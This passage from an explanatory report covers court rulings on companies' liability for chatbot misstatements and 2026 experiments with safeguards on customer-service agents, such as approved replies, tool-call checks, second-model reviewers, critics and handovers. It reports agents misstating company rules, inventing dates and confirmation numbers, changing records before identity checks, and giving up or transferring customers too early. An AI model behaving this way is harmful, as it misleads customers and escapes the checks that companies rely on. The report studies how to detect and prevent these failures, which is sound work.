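Google also argued more generally that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users can check, but ruled that this doesn't remove responsibility for a false statement. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold publishers responsible for a front page that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects the impression it gives. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

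New York City offered its chatbot as an easier way to find rules spread over 2,000 web pages, then told users to check its answers against those pages. Gal criticizes Woolworths on similar grounds for promoting Olive as a trusted assistant while warning in the chat that it may make mistakes.

But warnings did help the AI companies in Hangzhou and Georgia. This is partly because Riehl was a journalist who could compare the summary with the lawsuit, and the student was already arguing with the chatbot about whether it was right. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the airline's own website, and readers of the Google summary saw no sign in the text that it might be unreliable. A warning probably matters more for a general chatbot than for a service agent that answers questions about its own company.

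Neither Moffatt nor the Munich case settles how a clear, prominent warning from a service agent would affect the company's liability. Rivers did not have to consider such a warning in Moffatt. Air Canada didn't submit its contract terms, so he rejected its defence that they protected it. A company that provided its terms might succeed with this defence, although consumer protection law limits such exclusions in many countries.

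### How much care a company owes

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The company has to take reasonable care, but does not have to guarantee that every answer is correct. Air Canada did not explain how it had tested or maintained the chatbot and lost on this point, so the decision gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough.

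The Hangzhou court also considered whether the provider was at fault. It regarded the chatbot as a service and therefore rejected strict product liability, under which a company is liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The provider had warned users about the system's limits and had safeguards against hallucinations, and the student had not shown any actual harm. Cai concludes from the recent cases that courts increasingly expect providers to manage and reduce the risk. If so, a company's measured failure rates could become evidence for or against it.

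The publishers in Munich didn't have to prove fault, because German law generally requires it for damages but not for a demand that someone stop violating one's rights. The judges considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint, but left the question open because the publishers had complained twice and Google still hadn't compared the summary with its sources. They rejected Google's proposal to limit this duty to obvious violations, reasoning that people would then have no protection against less obvious falsehoods, since the people who wrote the linked pages had never made the claim and couldn't be sued for it.

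Google's strongest practical objection was that such liability would make AI in search engines impossible. The judges found that Google had offered no evidence for this and suggested that automatic checks could compare each summary with its sources. They also considered AI summaries less essential than search itself, since users can still find information through the links. An appeal court could weigh Google's objection differently, especially if Google shows how many false claims the checks would miss and how many correct summaries they would block.

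Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, point out that Moffatt is a small-claims tribunal decision and doesn't bind South African courts. No reported case in South Africa had tested corporate liability for chatbots by October 2026. They still expect the country's courts to find Moffatt's reasoning persuasive, because South African law already covers negligent misrepresentation and misleading statements to consumers.

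## Experiments on limiting and checking what the system says

The Air Canada and Cursor incidents both began when an AI system misstated company rules. A company can reduce this risk by limiting what the model may write, checking what it is about to do, or passing the conversation to a person. Each safeguard makes the system handle fewer requests, take longer or become more rigid.

An invented refund request makes the designs easier to compare. A customer used a debit card to buy a kettle from an online shop, and it arrived broken. The customer asks for the money on their new card by Friday. The shop refunds only delivered orders, only to the card used for the purchase, and only after the customer has agreed to the details. Its rules don't cover how quickly the money arrives. The system could refund the wrong card, issue the refund without the customer's agreement, or promise that the money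 will arrive by Friday.

### Approved replies chosen by a model

In the most restricted design, employees write every reply in advance. A model scores how well each stored reply fits the conversation, and the program sends the best match, such as "We can only refund the card you paid with. To return an item, open your order and choose Return." The program can't make a promise that no employee wrote. If no reply scores above a set threshold, the program passes the customer to a human representative.

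The model can still choose the wrong reply. For example, the words "new card" might lead it to a reply about changing the card saved in an account. A stored reply can also be wrong, as Air Canada's may have been, but an employee can find the mistake by reading the list of replies.

In Takanobu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, a system that picked from human-written sentences completed nearly twice as many tasks as one that generated its sentences with a neural network. That network was far weaker than current models, so the gap would probably be much smaller today. The main drawback of approved replies is that they cover only the questions somebody anticipated.

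### Generated sentences with facts from a database

The model can write the sentence but leave placeholders for the facts, as the GPT-2 systems did: "I can refund [amount] to your card ending in [last four digits]. Shall I go ahead?" The program then looks up the order and fills in the details, which are correct as long as it has found the right order. But the model still writes the words around the placeholders, so it can invent a date, as in "[amount] will reach you by Friday". Developers also have to define a placeholder for every kind of fact.

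A program can instead check the facts after the model writes them. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested this on research-type tasks that small open models carried out with tools. One check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. Another determined whether the agent had made every tool call the task required.

The total check caught 60% of the failures, and the two checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms on the 63 correct runs. A statistical monitor of the agent's behaviour caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

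These were not service tasks, and the method suits claims that a program can recompute. If the tool supplies a plausible but wrong price, the total still adds up and the error passes the check. A promise about Friday would also pass unless the shop had written a check for dates.

### Fixed workflows

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper on building industrial systems, set the goal of reliably executing business logic of any complexity. In a strict version of a system designed for this goal, the model only interprets what the customer says, and code does the rest.

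For the refund, the model turns the message into a short command such as "refund, kettle, new card". The code looks up the order and finds that the shop has delivered it and that the customer paid with a different card. It sends a prewritten message that names the card it can refund and asks if that is all right. The customer types "fine, whatever", the model interprets this as a yes, and the code issues the refund. The customer gets no answer about Friday unless somebody added a step for that question.

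Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested a looser version in which the model also wrote the replies. Their state machine divides the conversation into stages, such as checking identity, planning and carrying out changes. Code decides when to move to the next stage, and the model can use only some of the tools in each stage.

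Lim and colleagues ran the system once on each of the 97 banking tasks in τ-Knowledge. When the agents received the right documents, the state machine significantly lowered first-try success for four of the five models. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro:

| Design | First-try success | Tasks with a record change before the identity check | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.2% | 4.3% | $0.009 |
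| State machine | 20.0% | 4.4% | $0.016 |
| Plain agent with one rule on its tools | 49.0% | 0% | $0.022 |

The state machine was supposed to prevent changes before the identity check, but the code had to infer the conversation's stage, and when it inferred wrongly, the model could change a record without the check. In the last row, a program intercepts any call that would change a record until the identity check has succeeded. None of the 467 changes went through before the check, and success didn't fall. The cost more than doubled because the additional step made some conversations longer.

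### Checking each action before it runs

That last row is a simple case of a more general design, in which the agent writes freely but a program checks its tool calls before they run. Suppose the agent tries to refund the kettle to the new card. The program compares the call with the company rules. The retail rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper, track each order's original payment method, which this check needs. The program blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent explains the rule to the customer, gets their agreement, and proposes a refund to the old card, which the program allows.

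Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that their program allows a call only if the written rules do. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters then attempted each task once:

| Condition | First-try success | Forbidden changes that went through |
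|---|---|---|
| No checks | 72.7% | at least 33 |
| Checks that only refuse | 68.9% | 0 |
| Checks that name the broken rule and suggest a next step | 70.9% | 0 |

Overall, explaining refusals recovered about half of the success lost to the checks. For the largest model, though, success was 77.7% without checks, 75.9% with unexplained refusals and 71.2% with explained ones. Each task was attempted only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

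A proof covers only the rules that somebody has written down, and the translation can contain errors. In the 2026 paper *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model translated the airline's rules into 16 prohibitions, which gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 test cases. Without these prohibitions, an agent made a change that was missing from the answer key, or made one with the wrong details, in 54 of 100 runs. Some of those changes may not have broken any rule. For example, if a customer has ordered two kettles, the rules may allow a refund for either, including the one the customer wants to keep.

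Rules about the conversation are harder to write as code, because customers can agree in many different ways. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depended on the conversation or on earlier lookups. They had a second model read the whole conversation, the company rules and a checklist before each record change, then either approve the change or tell the agent what was missing. Each agent attempted the 50 airline tasks four times:

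| Agent | pass^4, no check | pass^4, code-only check | pass^4, second model | Change in first-try success with the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | +7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | +3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | about 0 |

Gemini's average hardly changed, but its successes became more concentrated in tasks that it completed every time. The code-only check, which couldn't see the conversation, lowered first-try success for all three agents because it blocked too many legitimate changes.

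The gains came mostly from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With the second model as a check, all three agents refused in every run, whereas GPT 5.4 and Gemini had previously done so every time on only 18 of the 24. The check did not make these two agents better at the 26 tasks that required a change, where GPT 5.4 still succeeded every time on only five and Gemini on six. In the retail and telecom domains, it gained GPT 5.4 only one task out of 114 in each.

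When a change was necessary, the second model also added about two to four turns to conversations of 18 to 23 turns, and each proposed change required an extra model call. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes instead, pass^4 rose by only 4 points.

### Spending extra deliberation on hard requests

Applying such checks to every conversation wastes time on easy requests. Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tried to reserve them for hard ones. After each customer message, a short model call labels the conversation simple or complex. Cancelling a single order is simple. The kettle refund is complex because the retail instructions classify any request about a damaged item that way. "Exchange it if you have another in stock, otherwise refund me" is also complex because the agent has to keep the second option in mind. Once a conversation is labelled complex,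 the agent follows a more careful set of instructions and reconsiders every record change before making it.

Chen and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded, so their results give neither first-try success nor pass^4. They identified 61 of the 114 retail tasks as having conflicting demands. Subtracting these from the totals gives the results for the other 53:

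| Simulated customer and agent | 61 tasks with conflicting demands | Other 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the gains on the conflicting tasks, which appear in all three rows, but the second row also shows a loss of 12 tasks. They report that the router sent only conflicting tasks to the careful path, so extra deliberation can't have caused the loss. It must have come from chance or some other difference between the two sets of runs, which could also explain a gain of four to eight tasks.

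The router also rarely chose the careful path. In the first setup, it did so in 29 of the 244 runs on conflicting tasks, or 12%. The airline results are more encouraging. Passes rose from 34 to 39 of 50 tasks for one agent and from 37 to 42 for the other.

On eight retail tasks that improved, the average conversation took 74 seconds instead of 36. The customer wrote only slightly more messages, so most of the added time was spent waiting.

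### Training agents from critiques of their mistakes

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used criticism during training. A 32-billion-parameter model attempted 500 retail tasks five times each. A group of language models with access to information hidden from that model then labelled each of its actions as valid or faulty and explained why.

The researchers trained a small critic model on these labels. The critic reviewed the actions in a new round of attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned small agents on the attempts that succeeded. For comparison, they fine-tuned other agents on successful attempts without critiques:

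| Agent | Training | Retail, first try | Retail, pass^4 | Airline, first try | Airline, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.2% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Successful attempts | 27.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Successful attempts with critiques | 26.1% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.1% | 5.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Successful attempts | 27.6% | 12.2% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
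| Qwen3-8B | Successful attempts with critiques | 30.0% | 14.8% | 9.5% | 6.0% |

On retail tasks, most of the improvement in first-try success came from ordinary training on successful attempts. The critiques added three to four points to pass^4, which amounts to a few tasks. The agents were trained only on retail tasks, and the smaller one became much worse at airline tasks. A shop that trained its agent this way would have to retest everything else the agent does, as with UBAR.

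The critic was more useful when it reviewed actions live. Adding the larger of two trained critics to the 32-billion-parameter agent barely changed first-try success (31.7% without it, 30.4% with it) but raised pass^4 from 11.5% to 19.5%, averaged over four domains. Using GPT-4.1 as the critic, with written instructions but without this training, lowered first-try success to 22.8% and pass^4 to 6.0%. GPT-4.1 objected to about two thirds of the agent's valid actions, compared with 15% for the trained critic, and so caused needless revisions.

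Using a general model as a critic helped Kang and colleagues' agents but harmed this one. Their critics were newer models, reviewed only changes to records, and had a checklist for each tool. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

### Repairing a failure during the conversation

The system can try again if it detects a failure before the customer has acted on it. Suppose the agent writes that it will refund £45 when the order record shows £40. A program detects the mismatch, discards everything after the last lookup, and has the model continue from there.

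Dubey tested several versions of this on 55 failed runs. Retrying alone corrected 16%, and telling the model which check had failed corrected 45%. Adding the detailed finding, which often included the correct total, corrected 36%, though the difference from 45% could be chance. Telling the model which check had failed raised average success over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It took about one extra model call per run, and no correct run became wrong. Dubey measured average success, not pass^k.

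Retrying doesn't help when a tool is broken, because the model receives the same bad result. In a refund conversation, the repair also has to come before the tool call, because discarding the agent's last steps doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong card.

### Handing over to a human representative

In a handover, the system stops and passes the conversation to a human representative, ideally with the order record and the proposed action. The representative reads that the customer wants the refund on a different card by Friday, explains the rule, finds out when the bank will pay, and issues the refund. Handovers make customers wait and take up staff time. In Borovkov and colleagues' live trial, staff spent 38 seconds per customer approving the end of each session.

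Handover reduces failures only if the system passes on the conversations it would otherwise get wrong. On the airline tasks, agents' own confidence ratings predict failures poorly. Another model can read the conversation and flag failures instead. When Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role on the research-type tasks, it detected 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of correct runs.

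If a service agent handled 1,000 conversations and failed in 200, a judge this accurate would hand staff about 110 of the failures, along with 42 conversations that were going well. The agent would keep the other 848 and fail in 90 of them. Staff would take on 15% of the conversations, and the agent's failure rate would fall by almost half, from 20% to about 11%. But the rate for service tasks could be quite different, and the judge would have to detect each failure before the agent acted.

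Agents also transfer customers too readily. *Think Before You Act*, a 2026 paper, finds that giving up too early is the main failure on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Its system has a list of troubleshooting steps for each kind of problem. Before the agent transfers the customer or says nothing more can be done, a decision model estimates which steps remain. If any do, the system sends the agent back once with the list. The instruction not to treat an undiscussed condition as ruled out was especially important when a model prepared these lists. Without it, the system would treat roaming as irrelevant because nobody had asked whether the customer was abroad.

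The system also checks record changes, so its results can't be credited to the handover check alone. On the telecom tasks, the average pass^3 of eight models rose by 16.9 points, and the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) rose by 16.0. The main results don't include first-try success. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, with its pass^3 rising from 39.5% to 80.7%.

On the airline tasks, refusing or transferring a customer is often correct. The handover check flagged 26% of the handovers in airline conversations that had otherwise succeeded, so the researchers turned it off. With only the check on record changes running, pass^3 rose for four airline agents and fell for two. After a limited number of revisions, the system runs the agent's next proposal without checking it, so unlike Sankar and colleagues' program, it can't guarantee that the agent follows the rules.

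A system that waits for customers to show anger before handing them to a person has a clear signal, but the Taobao trial suggested that by then the person may be unable to save the conversation.

### Whether stronger models make fixed workflows unnecessary

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, argue that advances in models have made outside control of these conversations unnecessary. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a complete procedure in its instructions and compared it with the same model under LangGraph, a widely used framework that gives the model the instructions for one step at a time. Each system held 200 conversations with a simulated customer in each domain:

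| Procedure | Failures, whole procedure in the instructions | Failures, LangGraph | Cost per conversation, whole procedure | Cost per conversation, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | 11.5% | 24.0% | $0.10 | $0.08 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps | 0.5% | 9.0% | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 5.0% | 17.0% | $0.22 | $0.17 |

LangGraph made extra model calls to choose the next step, and a wrong choice could make the conversation loop or end early. A Claude model judged the conversations, and GPT-4.1 later rejudged them. GPT-4.1 found a significant advantage for the full procedure in 11 of 15 comparisons and for LangGraph in none. But neither judge compared the final records with a correct answer.

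Lim and colleagues got a similar result with their state machine, which includes a check on the records, so there is good evidence that steering a capable model step by step often makes it worse. Neither experiment tests the strict workflow, in which the model only interprets the customer and employees write the replies. In both experiments, the model could still make a false promise.

Lim and colleagues also added written procedures to the agent's instructions, without forcing it to follow them. When the agent had to search for documents, the procedures helped on 37 of the 59 tasks where they changed the result. When it already had the right documents, they helped on only 36 of 85 such tasks. The benefit did not shrink steadily as models became more capable, so a stronger model may still need the procedures if it can't find the relevant rules.

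The case for removing checks on actions is weaker. In *Think Before You Act*, Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model without the added checks, and they still raised its telecom pass^3 from 74.6% to 82.5%. That is less than half the average gain, which suggests that stronger models benefit less. Kang and colleagues' check also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most reliable of their three agents, less than the other two.

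The opposing view is that a system should never make a promise through generated text alone. Checks on tool calls can miss such promises, because a system can make one without calling a tool. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their system would miss an agent that promises a refund but never issues one. Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt without changing any record. Cao and colleagues found faults such as invented confirmation numbers in conversations that left the database in the correct state.

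These findings support checking generated promises before customers see them, but they don't show that employees must write every sentence. None of the 2026 experiments compared how many false promises a current model makes with approved wording and with free wording. The closest live evidence comes from Borovkov and colleagues' support centre, where staff rejected far more of the AI's suggested messages than of its suggested clicks, though sometimes only as a matter of taste.
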